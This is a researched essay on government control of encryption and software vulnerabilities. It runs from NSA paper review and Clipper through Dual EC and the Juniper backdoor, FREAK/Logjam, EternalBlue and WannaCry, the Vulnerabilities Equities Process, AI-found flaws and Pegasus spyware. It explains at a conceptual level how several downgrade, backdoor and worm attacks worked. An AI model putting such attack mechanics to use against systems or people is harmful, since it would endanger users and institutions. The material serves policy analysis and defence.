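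In 1981 a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, together with the NSA's general counsel, recommended a voluntary system of review. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA could ask for changes or a delay, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of whom the agency would choose. No one had to take part or comply. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought it could be the first step to a compulsory system.

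By 1982, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under the system, objected to two, and settled both cases with the authors. The agency was still dissatisfied, because a paper with a major discovery could reach many readers before the agency's reviewers had finished. The system lasted about a decade and then, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

Researchers won this dispute largely because they could take it to the public. Universities offered legal support, newspapers defended the freedom to publish, and constitutional protection of speech made a ban risky for the government. In 2026, the NSA reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. Both companies need the government's goodwill, and the public learned of the request only from the press.

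The NSA had feared that foreign governments and companies would adopt the new methods, but Inman recalled that they did so much more slowly than the agency had expected. By 2014 he was more worried about weak protection, citing the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter aircraft. He said that if he faced the decision again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could make good encryption available.

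### Export limits and the PGP investigation

Americans could always encrypt their own messages as strongly as they liked. But the government classed encryption as a munition, and selling it abroad required an arms licence from the State Department. Companies could get permission to export weak versions, usually limited in the 1990s to 512-bit RSA keys and 40-bit keys for encrypting the messages themselves. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, which a well-equipped agency could search. The rules discouraged companies from making strong encryption standard in products they hoped to sell worldwide.

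Export rules could also apply to knowledge. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) describes how officials used them to restrict research talks inside the United States, reasoning that a talk became an export if a foreigner was in the audience. The Commerce Department used similar reasoning in June 2026, when it barred foreigners living in the United States from using two of Anthropic's models.

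Software made the limits hard to enforce. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave anyone strong encryption for email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet, and in 1993 federal investigators began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Supporters published the program's code as a printed book, which the export rules did not cover. The government dropped the investigation in January 1996 without charging him.

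Foreign programmers could also write strong encryption themselves. Some American companies hired developers abroad, because importing strong encryption was easier than exporting it.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt phone calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so they persuaded AT&T to switch to a chip designed by the NSA and promised to buy many of the new devices. The government announced the chip, called Clipper, in April 1993. It had a strong cipher, and companies could export it freely, unlike other products with strong encryption. In return, the government would keep a way to decrypt every call.

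Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes how this was supposed to work:

1. Two phones agree on a fresh key for the call.
2. Each chip sends the other a block of data containing its serial number and a copy of the call's key, locked with a key unique to that chip.
3. Police with legal authority record the call and the block.
4. They send the serial number to two government agencies, each of which holds half of the chip's key.
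5. The police combine the halves, unlock the call's key and listen.

The chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a valid block from the other side. But the receiving chip did not know the other chip's key, so it could check only a 16-bit checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the data that has 65,536 possible values. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could try made-up blocks until one passed. The user would then have the full strength of the NSA's cipher, and the police would get no useful information from the block.

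Blaze's discovery was on the front page of the *New York Times* in the spring of 1994. NIST replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the flaw did not expose anyone's calls to eavesdroppers, and that the search took 28 minutes by Blaze's own estimate, too long for setting up a phone call. It added that anyone who wanted to avoid the police would choose a simpler method, such as a different encryption device. This was true, but it was also a good argument against the chip, because it meant the chip could only catch criminals who did not bother to avoid it.

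Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even without the flaw. A growing store of everyone's keys would have been a very attractive target for thieves. The cipher was secret, so outsiders had to take its quality on trust. Clipper also required a special chip just as ordinary software was making encryption nearly free. Only AT&T ever sold a full product based on Clipper.

### The case for keeping access

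Officials' strongest argument concerned court-approved wiretaps on suspects such as kidnappers or terrorist cells. They were not mainly defending mass surveillance. If the suspects' phones encrypt every call, the court's order is useless, and no later court can recover the lost evidence. Determined criminals could always have found strong encryption, but many criminals are careless and use whatever is in the phone. Once strong encryption became standard, they would get it without trying. Agencies collecting foreign intelligence faced the same problem on a larger scale.

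Early figures did not support the fear that encryption would defeat wiretaps. In the most recent official report when Blaze wrote in 2011, six of 3,194 American wiretaps encountered encryption, and none of those six failed because of it. Blaze attributes this to a change in police methods. The text of a message, or its key, usually exists unprotected on some computer, and investigators can get it there, openly or secretly.

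These figures leave out wiretaps that the police never requested because they expected to hear nothing, and they do not cover intelligence agencies. They also predate the renewed warnings that began in 2014, when American officials complained that encryption was blocking their access to communications. Getting unencrypted text from a suspect's device often requires breaking into it, so strong encryption also gave governments a new reason to collect software vulnerabilities.

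### The Bernstein case and the end of the limits

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he would need an arms licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that computer code is speech, which the Constitution protects. A federal judge agreed in 1996 that code is speech, and an appeals panel also ruled for Bernstein in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling so that a larger group of its judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 before they decided it. As a result, the case never produced a final ruling from a higher court.

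The new rules let companies export mass-market products with strong encryption without a special licence. By then the limits were costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone who wanted it. The courts added pressure but did not end the controls by themselves. No plaintiff like Bernstein has yet tested whether the same protection covers an AI model's weights, which are numbers that no person can read as an argument or an instruction.

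### FREAK and Logjam

Software makers had built the export limits into the protocol that protects web traffic. American servers had to support both strong and weak keys, so each browser and server began by agreeing on which to use. After 2000 nobody needed the weak option, but many servers still offered it.

In 2015 researchers found an attack on these leftovers, which they named FREAK. Suppose a customer opens a bank's website over a café's wireless network that an attacker controls:

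1. The customer's browser asks the bank for normal, strong encryption.
2. The attacker changes the request so that it asks for the old export version.
3. The bank's server sends a 512-bit key.
4. Because of a programming error, the browser accepts the weak key although it never asked for one.
5. The attacker, having found the two primes behind the key, can read and change everything that passes.

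Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) reports that researchers using rented computers broke each 512-bit key in about seven and a half hours for $104. Many servers kept the same weak key until someone restarted them, so breaking one key could expose many connections. Of 14 million sites with certificates that browsers trust, 36.7 per cent still supported the weak keys. These included the White House and NSA websites, and the researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's.

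Logjam, which a partly overlapping group announced two months later, exploited a flaw in the protocol rather than a programming error in the browser. It targeted the key-agreement method that Diffie and Hellman had published. That method depends on a large prime number, which servers can safely share if it is large enough. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that 8.4 per cent of the million most popular sites still allowed 512-bit primes, and that 92 per cent of those sites used one of two such primes. After a week of computing for each prime, an attacker could break any single connection that used it in about 70 seconds. In 2016 a third attack, DROWN, affected a quarter of popular sites, according to the lecture slides *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*.

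These accounts describe demonstrations by researchers, not thefts, and browser makers and website operators closed the gaps within weeks or months. But the people at risk in 2015 included Americans using modern browsers, whom the export limits were never meant to expose. Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, concludes that the rules weakened the protocol's design so much that they directly harmed users of modern cryptography. Weak methods remained in use for 15 years after the policy ended, which is one reason to expect that old cryptography will also remain in use after the move to post-quantum standards.

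### Dual EC and the Juniper break-in

Encryption needs random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. Dual EC is a random-number generator that the NSA designed and NIST published as a standard in 2006. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a whole number is easy, but working backwards from the result to find that number is practically impossible.

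The generator keeps a secret number *s*. It calculates *s × Q* and releases most of the digits as its random output. It also calculates *s × P*, which gives the next secret number. Now suppose that someone chose the points and knows a number *d* for which *P = d × Q*. That person can take the output, guess the few missing digits (again 65,536 possibilities) and multiply by *d*:

*d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P*

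The result is the generator's next secret, which can be used to compute every random number that follows. Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007. As far as anyone knows, Dual EC is safe from anyone without *d*. In 2013 the *New York Times*, drawing on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the agency had built the weakness deliberately, and NIST withdrew its recommendation.

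Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, had used Dual EC since 2008 in its NetScreen devices, which companies and the federal government used to link their offices securely. Juniper had replaced the standard Q with its own. In 2013 it assured customers that they were safe because the devices also passed the output through a second generator. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reverse-engineered the software and found that a programming error had kept the second generator from ever running.

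By then, unknown intruders had already changed Juniper's source code, replacing its Q with their own in 2012. Green's *On Juniper backdoor* (2015) notes that they made no major change to the encryption and altered only its parameters. Juniper distributed the altered software to its customers from about September 2012 until December 2015. During that time, anyone with the *d* that matched the new Q could read many of the connections just by recording them. Checkoway and colleagues bought a device, installed a Q for which they knew *d*, and decrypted its recorded traffic.

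### "Nobody but us"

The NSA uses the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a weakness that it can exploit and others supposedly cannot. On this view, the agency does not have to choose between spying and protecting US citizens, because a flaw that only it can exploit does not expose them to anyone else. Its advantage might be a secret key, as in Clipper, or more computing power than anyone else can afford.

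Adrian and colleagues estimated that a state could afford the preparation needed to attack Diffie and Hellman's method with a 1024-bit prime, which was then in wide use. A criminal gang could not have done this in 2015. Preparing for one prime would allow eavesdropping on 18 per cent of popular secure websites, and preparing for a second would allow it on 66 per cent of one common kind of private network. They also found that leaked NSA documents were consistent with the agency having done something similar.

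But an advantage in computing power does not last. Researchers first publicly broke a 512-bit RSA key in 1999, and by 2015 breaking one cost $104. The agency therefore has to judge how quickly its rivals will catch up and warn users in time. Even a well-informed insider can badly misjudge that pace, as Ellis's paper of July 1976 shows.

Juniper also showed that an intruder can take over an exclusive means of access even if its secret never leaks. The attackers did not need to learn the secret behind the original Q. They replaced Q with their own, so a system that already gave access to whoever held the right number now gave it to them. No test of the devices' output could have revealed the change, because numbers from either Q look equally random.

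This evidence has limits. Juniper has never explained how it generated its original Q, and nobody has shown that the NSA or anyone else held the matching *d*. An intruder able to edit Juniper's code might also have planted something else. Software released from April 2013 did contain a planted master password that gave full control of the devices and also went unnoticed until 2015. Checkoway and colleagues answer that adding secret decryption to a product without such a feature usually takes many invasive changes, which reviewers are more likely to notice, while replacing a number in an existing design takes very few.

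The same weakness could affect restricted access to AI models. An intruder who could alter OpenAI's list of approved customers would not need to steal the weights or bypass the filters. OpenAI could at least check the list for unexpected names, whereas Juniper's customers had nothing to inspect.

The intruders' identity and the full damage are still unclear. PCrisk's *New Investigations Shed Light on the Juniper Attacks* quotes a later press investigation, which reported that the break-in had left US military agencies open to years of spying. If so, an algorithm from the agency that protects American military communications helped someone else to read them. Juniper's first repair restored its original Q, and the company promised to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings. Juniper did not explain the episode even when Congress held a hearing, so customers who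 sent confidential traffic through the devices cannot find out whether anyone read it.

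## The NSA's stored exploits: EternalBlue and WannaCry

For more than five years the NSA used EternalBlue, a hidden way into Microsoft Windows. Someone stole it and published it in April 2017. Within eleven weeks, hackers whom the United States later linked to North Korea and Russia had used it to disable computers around the world, including those of hospitals, ports and factories. The NSA did not carry out any of these attacks.

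### The exploit and the theft

The NSA called the exploit EternalBlue. It used a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files and printers over a network. An attacker sent messages that made Windows miscalculate how much memory it needed, so some of the data in them spilled into memory reserved for other purposes. By choosing that data carefully, the attacker could run any program on the machine with full control, without anyone there opening a file or clicking a link.

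Former NSA employees described the exploit's history anonymously to the Washington Post, in a report that the Daily Herald reprinted as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. The staff who used EternalBlue marvelled at its power and at the havoc it could cause if it leaked. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to tell Microsoft about, but the agency kept using it. According to SC Magazine, unnamed officials defended this as necessary for gathering foreign intelligence. They may be right, but the public cannot judge, because whatever EternalBlue helped the agency learn is still secret.

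In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA tools for breaking into network equipment made by Cisco, Fortinet and others. Fortune (2016) reported that some officials first suspected a leaker like Edward Snowden or a Russian break-in at the agency's headquarters. Investigators came to doubt both explanations and looked at whether an NSA operative had mistakenly left the tools on an outside computer. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were.

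| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2012 or earlier | The NSA is already using EternalBlue |
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish their first batch of NSA tools |
| Early 2017 | The NSA, having learned of the theft, warns Microsoft about the flaw |
| March 14, 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch |
| April 14, 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| May 12, 2017 | WannaCry starts to spread |
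| June 27, 2017 | NotPetya starts to spread |

The warning to Microsoft gave Windows users a month to install the patch before anyone could download the exploit. But as Goodin points out in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, the NSA did not tell the public how serious the flaw was. Microsoft rated the patch critical, but it gives many patches that rating, so a hospital's IT department had no way of knowing that this one closed a hole thieves could already use.

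Other hackers may have had some of the agency's methods earlier. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using a version of a related NSA tool since March 2016, and suggested that the group might have copied the tool from an attack the group had observed.

### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself, in a simple cycle:

1. An infected computer searches its own network and the internet for machines that accept Windows file-sharing messages.
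2. It sends each one the EternalBlue messages.
3. An unpatched machine runs the code hidden in them, which installs a copy of WannaCry.
4. The copy encrypts the machine's files, demands about $300 in Bitcoin and starts its own search.

The attack infected more than 300,000 computers (SC Magazine) in at least 150 countries (Fortune, 2017). It slowed on the first evening, when a British researcher noticed that each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address before doing anything else. He registered the address, and copies that could reach it stopped spreading, which prevented much greater damage.

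British hospitals were among the worst affected. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run England's public hospitals and health services, and infected 595 doctors' practices. Staff could not open patient records or use some scanners. Patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency treatment. The health service identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at more than 19,000. The health department later put the cost at £92 million, most of it for restoring and improving computer systems. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion.

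### NotPetya

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but paying did not recover the files. Its makers hid it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used for their taxes. It spread from Ukraine through the internal networks of international companies. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

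NotPetya spread through EternalBlue, but it also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others. It would probably have crossed many company networks without EternalBlue, so it would be wrong to blame the NSA's stock of exploits for the whole $10 billion in damage. WannaCry is a clearer case of harm from that stock, because it depended on the stolen exploit to spread.

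### Who had the patch and who did not

Microsoft's patch corrected the calculation, so the same messages no longer harmed a patched computer. The patch fully protected machines from WannaCry but only partly from NotPetya, which could log in to a patched machine with a stolen password.

Most of the computers that WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had released a free patch for 59 days before the attack. The British health service had told its organisations to install the patch, but nobody had checked whether they did. Some hospitals could not easily update the computers that controlled their scanners, because the manufacturer had to approve the change. Other hospitals still used Windows XP, for which Microsoft offered a free patch only after the attack had begun.

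Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed the government for "stockpiling" software flaws that it could not keep secret, and compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison suggests how bad the NSA's security was, but it leaves out that EternalBlue, unlike a stolen missile, could be blocked remotely. Microsoft's patch protected every machine whose owner installed it.

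Earlier disclosure would probably have made some difference, even though many owners did not install Microsoft's patch. If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, owners would have had five years instead of two months to install it before WannaCry. Many would have replaced their computers in that time, and the new ones would have come with the patch. The delay mattered most to organisations that are slow to update, which are also the ones least able to recover.

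### How the US government decides what to keep

The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a zero-day or keep it, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. ("Equities" here are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw.) The current rules are in the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), which the White House published six months after WannaCry. They work as follows:

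1. An agency that learns of a zero-day reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day.
3. The agencies have five business days to claim an interest and to agree or object. If they disagree, they have seven more to settle the matter.
4. A review board, which meets monthly, decides by consensus or by vote. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council, the president's security staff.
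5. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency tells the software's maker, if possible within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders every year.

The board has ten members: the Departments of Defense, State, Justice, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the CIA, the Office of Management and Budget, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA and the military's Cyber Command attend as part of the Defense Department. No software company, hospital or foreign government has a seat. The board can also choose an option between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret, such as limiting how agencies use it or telling certain organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

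The board considers defence, intelligence and military operations, law enforcement, business and foreign relations. To judge the danger, it looks at how common the product is, how much people rely on it, and how severe the flaw is. EternalBlue must have scored near the top on all three measures, but the same qualities made it valuable to spies. Weighing the danger of a flaw against its intelligence value is therefore hardest for the most serious flaws.

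The rules let an agency skip the review if a seller or foreign partner supplied the flaw under an agreement that forbids disclosure, or if the flaw belongs to certain sensitive operations. A classified annex gives the details. The agency still reports these flaws to the board's chair, and the board's members learn how many each agency has excluded. The exemption for purchased flaws matters because a seller who wants to sell the same flaw to several customers has a reason to insist on secrecy, and such a flaw is more likely to reach somebody hostile.

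### What the public can check

The process began in 2010, but the government did not admit its existence until 2014, when researchers found a serious flaw called Heartbleed in widely used encryption software. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known of the flaw for two years. The government denied this and described the process to show that it favoured disclosure. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* quotes Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, as saying that until 2013 only the NSA itself reviewed the flaws it held. If the former employees' dates are right, EternalBlue's first years in use fall in that period, so other agencies may have had no say in it at first.

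Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) makes the harsher criticism that the agency seems to have used the process only once it could no longer stop the exploit from becoming public. The timing supports this, since the danger to Windows users had not changed for years, but in early 2017 the NSA lost its monopoly on the exploit.

Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws they reviewed. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence first published a count in its *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which reports that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the year to September 2023. Of these, 29 were new to the process, and the board had kept the other ten secret in at least one earlier year. The office does not track how many of the 39 have been patched.

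The page omits how many flaws the government kept, the number outsiders need most. If the 90 per cent claim held for that year's new cases, the board would have kept about three, not counting exempt flaws and those left from earlier years. The government also didn't say why it disclosed the ten old ones. If agencies had caught foreign hackers using them, that would be direct evidence of how often rivals find the same flaws as the NSA.

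Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts that the board can judge the risk. Even Microsoft finds it hard to learn which medical devices and cash machines contain a given piece of its code. Senator Ron Wyden's office complains that outsiders cannot see how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones. Congress has required only the annual report by law. The rest is policy that a president can change, and Jason Healey of Columbia University told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default. In *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, Willcockson argues that Congress should write the process into law, with disclosure as the default. The NSA could still have argued for keeping EternalBlue secret under such a law, but it would have had to persuade other departments.

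### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The case for keeping a software flaw secret depends partly on how likely others are to find it. If they are unlikely to, secrecy does outsiders little harm unless someone steals the information. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often flaws are rediscovered and got different answers.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, is based on rare access to the records of a private group that developed exploits, some of them for government use. The records covered more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. More than half of the underlying flaws had not become public by March 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the stock in a typical year, under 1 per cent over 90 days, and 40 per cent over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted less than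 a year and a half.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked instead at reports sent to software makers. They collected more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, the encryption software that had contained Heartbleed. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when two different parties reported it. Their first version, in July, put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent a year. They then learned that many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting twice, and removed them. The corrected rate, published in October, was 12.7 per cent overall, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android. The rate for OpenSSL was lower than for Chrome, but it was based on only two duplicates among 57 flaws.

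The rates differ mainly because the studies covered different people. Researchers who report flaws for a reward often search the same popular programs with similar automatic tools, so they find the same flaws. A group that builds exploits may work by hand and look for flaws that those tools miss. The studies also covered different periods. Herr and colleagues could detect a second report only if it came before the patch, but for Chrome and Android most rediscovery came within a month of the first report.

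The gap may also be smaller than it looks. If a steady 5.7 per cent of a stock became public each year, the average flaw would stay secret for about 17 years, not 6.9. An average life of 6.9 years implies about 13 per cent become public each year, close to the October figure from Herr and colleagues. Ablon and Bogart's 5.7 per cent is the median of yearly figures that varied widely, so it is better to treat it as a low estimate.

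Neither study measured the chance that a hostile group finds the same flaw and says nothing, which is what officials most need to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes a similar point about the RAND study, which could count only the flaws that became public. In July, Herr and colleagues had estimated that up to a third of the zero-days detected in attacks each year might be rediscoveries of flaws that the US government was keeping secret, but they dropped that section from the October version. Of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' release, defenders had already found one in use and patched it, but five flaws from a stock of unknown size are very weak evidence of how often rediscovery happens.

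Even a low rate matters for a large stock. If each flaw has a chance *p* of rediscovery in a year, independently of the others, the chance that someone finds at least one of *n* flaws is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

| Flaws in the stock | Chance at 5.7 per cent each | Chance at 12.7 per cent each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 44% | 74% |
| 100 | 99.7% | Over 99.99% |

Even on the lower estimate, an agency with 100 flaws can therefore be almost certain that somebody else will find at least one within a year. It would expect to lose only about six, so stockpiling can look sensible to the holder. The calculation assumes that discoveries are independent, but they come in clusters, because a researcher who studies one component closely tends to find several flaws in it. Clustering makes years with no losses more likely, and also years with many. Theft is the extreme case, since the holder can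 lose the whole stock in a day.

### What AI does to stored exploits

These rates come from human researchers using tools from before 2017. One could update them directly by having different AI models search the same code separately and counting the flaws they find in common, but the evidence from 2026 is mostly indirect.

Microsoft, a partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, used Claude Mythos Preview on its own code. In April the model found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents at work. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* describes a mid-May meeting at which managers told engineers to treat May 31 as the day the rest of the world would catch up. An engineer asked whether adversaries would know about the same flaws the day after the model's release, and colleagues said yes. They were predicting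 what other people would find with the same model, and different models may find fewer of the same flaws. But overlap between models is at least plausible, because Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in encryption within months of each other.

If AI finds the flaws that spies have stored, the software's owners will patch them. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief (2026) predicts that intelligence agencies will lose sources this way and race to find new ones with their own AI. It also claims that some of the flaws Mythos found were exploits that states had built over decades. It offers no evidence for this, and a 27-year-old flaw may simply have gone unnoticed. The prediction is stronger, because an agency's stock must shrink if defenders find flaws faster, whether or not states already knew of them. The loss would be gradual, though, since stored exploits would still work wherever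 owners were slow to patch.

Attackers have also become faster at using flaws that are already public. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google's count of flaws from January 2025 to August 2026:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed per month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) |
| Zero-days exploited per month, on average | 8 (2025) | 11 (January to August 2026) |
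| All flaws seen exploited | 127 (all of 2025) | 141 (January to August 2026) |

Google's researchers think most of the growth comes from attacks on flaws that were already public, and that AI may be helping attackers turn patches and announcements into exploits. For example, after an AI research agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week. WannaCry's victims had 59 days to install Microsoft's patch before the attack. But attackers used only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, so the task is still manageable for defenders who know which flaws to fix first.

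### When a holder should use a weapon

Faster discovery also changes when it pays to attack. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built a mathematical model of someone who has one means of attack and must decide each year whether to use it or save it. Four quantities matter besides the stakes, meaning how much the holder would gain from using it today:

- persistence, *P*, the chance that an unused weapon still works next year
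- stealth, *S*, the chance that it still works next year if the holder uses it now
- the discount, *w*, which makes a gain next year worth less than the same gain today
- the value, *V*, of having a working weapon, given that the holder will use it at the best times

A holder who attacks gains the stakes *s* and keeps a chance *S* of having the weapon next year, which is worth *s + wSV* in total. A holder who waits gets nothing now and keeps the larger chance *P*, worth *wPV*. Attacking is therefore better when

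*s > wV(P − S)*

The right-hand side is the value the holder expects to lose by using the weapon. Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the discount is 0.9 and stealth is 0.3. If persistence is 0.9, the weapon is worth about 0.82 and the holder should attack when the stakes exceed 0.44, which happens in 56 per cent of years. If persistence falls to 0.5, the value drops to about 0.70 and the threshold to 0.13, so the holder should attack in 87 per cent of years, including many in which little is at stake.

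EternalBlue fits the model well. Its targets rarely noticed it, so using it barely raised the NSA's risk of losing it. *S* was therefore close to *P*, and the threshold for use was close to zero. That would explain why the agency used it for years instead of saving it for a war. Everybody notices an exploit that shuts down a power grid, so under the model its holder should wait for a crisis. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their exposure by what they see in quiet times, since attackers may be saving their worst weapons.

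They also concluded that more effort spent on finding flaws lowers persistence and leads holders to attack sooner. They were writing about the market for exploits, but the same reasoning suggests that AI, by speeding up rediscovery, encourages early use. A government that expects defenders to find its best exploit within months has less reason to save it. This is an inference from a simple model, which leaves out retaliation and covers a single weapon. Including AI's ability to replace lost exploits quickly would probably strengthen the conclusion, since a holder has less reason to save an exploit it can soon replace. The model also leaves out the people WannaCry hurt. The holder loses little if a thief uses the weapon on strangers, so that risk hardly affects its choice.

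### Rules for flaws that AI finds

The 2017 rules apply to any new flaw that the government learns about, whether a person or a machine found it, and no public revision seems to have added anything specific to AI. Healey and Daniel argued in *After the Flood* (September 2026) that the coming surge in AI-found vulnerabilities requires changes to the process. Their view carries weight because Daniel oversaw the process in the White House.

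The most obvious difficulty is volume. The Equities Process board meets once a month and disclosed 39 flaws in a year. The government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse is preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, an official at CISA said in MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. He added that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored". That may be true for a defender with limited time, but a person or program must still decide which few flaws the board sees.

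Gold Eagle could spare the board much of its work, because it passes flaws to software makers, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. This partly answers a complaint in *Policy Pulse* (2026) that the June executive order did not explain how the flaws would reach defenders. Under the 2017 rules, flaws that security researchers find and the government intends to disclose quickly are exempt from the board's review, and reports to Gold Eagle would probably qualify.

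That exemption is sensible, because a review would only delay the repair. But the NSA's director is one of the officials responsible for the clearinghouse, as the law firm Steptoe notes, so the agency may learn of many flaws before they are patched. Even without keeping a flaw secret, it could use it until the patch arrived. A published rule barring the NSA from attacking with anything it learns through Gold Eagle would remove that temptation and give companies a reason to keep reporting.

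## Export controls and agreements on commercial spyware

The NSA kept EternalBlue for its own use, but private companies sell similar tools to governments, including many that could not build them. The best known is Pegasus, the Israeli company NSO Group's program for taking over phones. Customers have used such tools against journalists, dissidents and foreign officials. Governments have responded with export controls, a blacklist, purchasing rules and a voluntary code. These are the most direct attempts so far to control cyber weapons sold by a few private companies.

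### What Pegasus does and who bought it

Pegasus uses exploits to get past a phone's protections and install itself unnoticed. The operator can then read messages and files, listen to calls and switch on the microphone and camera, according to Jacobs in *Pegasus creator NSO Group reboots under new ownership, eyes US market*. Encryption does not stop it, because it reads messages on the phone itself. Some versions need the target to tap a link. "Zero-click" versions exploit flaws in the software that handles incoming messages and calls, so they need no action from the target.

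NSO chose its customers, Israel's defence ministry had to license the exports, and the customers picked the targets. In 2016 the New York Times reported that NSO charged $500,000 for installation plus $650,000 to target ten iPhones, or about $115,000 a phone. At that price a government would spy on selected people rather than a whole population.

NSO says it sells only to vetted governments for fighting terrorism and serious crime. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Mexican authorities had used Pegasus to capture the drug lord Joaquín Guzmán, and that European investigators had used it to stop terrorist plots. Fourteen EU member states bought Pegasus, according to a European Parliament committee cited in Infostart's *Az ICE elismerte* (2026).

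Intelligence agencies had phone-hacking tools before NSO did, and competitors such as Hacking Team, Candiru, Paragon and Intellexa (the maker of Predator) sold their own. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in 2023 that at least 80 countries had bought such tools. By April 2026 its estimate was about 100, according to KUNR's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026).

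### What investigators found on the phones

In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages promising secrets about torture in Emirati prisons. He suspected a trap and sent them to the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. *The Million Dollar Dissident* (Marczak and Scott-Railton, 2016) reports that the link led to three exploits for previously unknown flaws in the iPhone, which would have installed the Pegasus spyware. Apple released a patch ten days after the researchers reported the flaws. An Emirati court later sentenced Mansoor to ten years in prison over his online posts.

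In 2021 a group of news organisations obtained a list of 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected as possible targets. Amnesty International examined 67 of the phones and found traces of Pegasus on 37, including 14 that showed only an attempted attack. A number's presence on the list does not prove that a customer attacked it, and the 67 phones were not a random sample, so these results cannot be used to estimate the infection rate across the list.

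Researchers also found Pegasus on the phones of people close to Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist whom Saudi agents murdered in Istanbul in 2018. NSO denies that the spyware helped the killers, and the finding does not prove that it did. Freedom House lists members of the European Parliament, British officials and US diplomats among other targets, so even governments with strong cyber agencies failed to protect their own staff.

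Most targets could do little to protect themselves, because updates do not stop a zero-day and zero-click attacks need no action from the device's owner. Since 2021 Apple has warned people it believes spyware operators have targeted, and since 2022 it has offered a restrictive setting that blocks some attacks. The best protection for the public came from researchers who caught exploits in use. One such discovery by the Citizen Lab led to a security update for more than a billion Apple devices, according to Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026).

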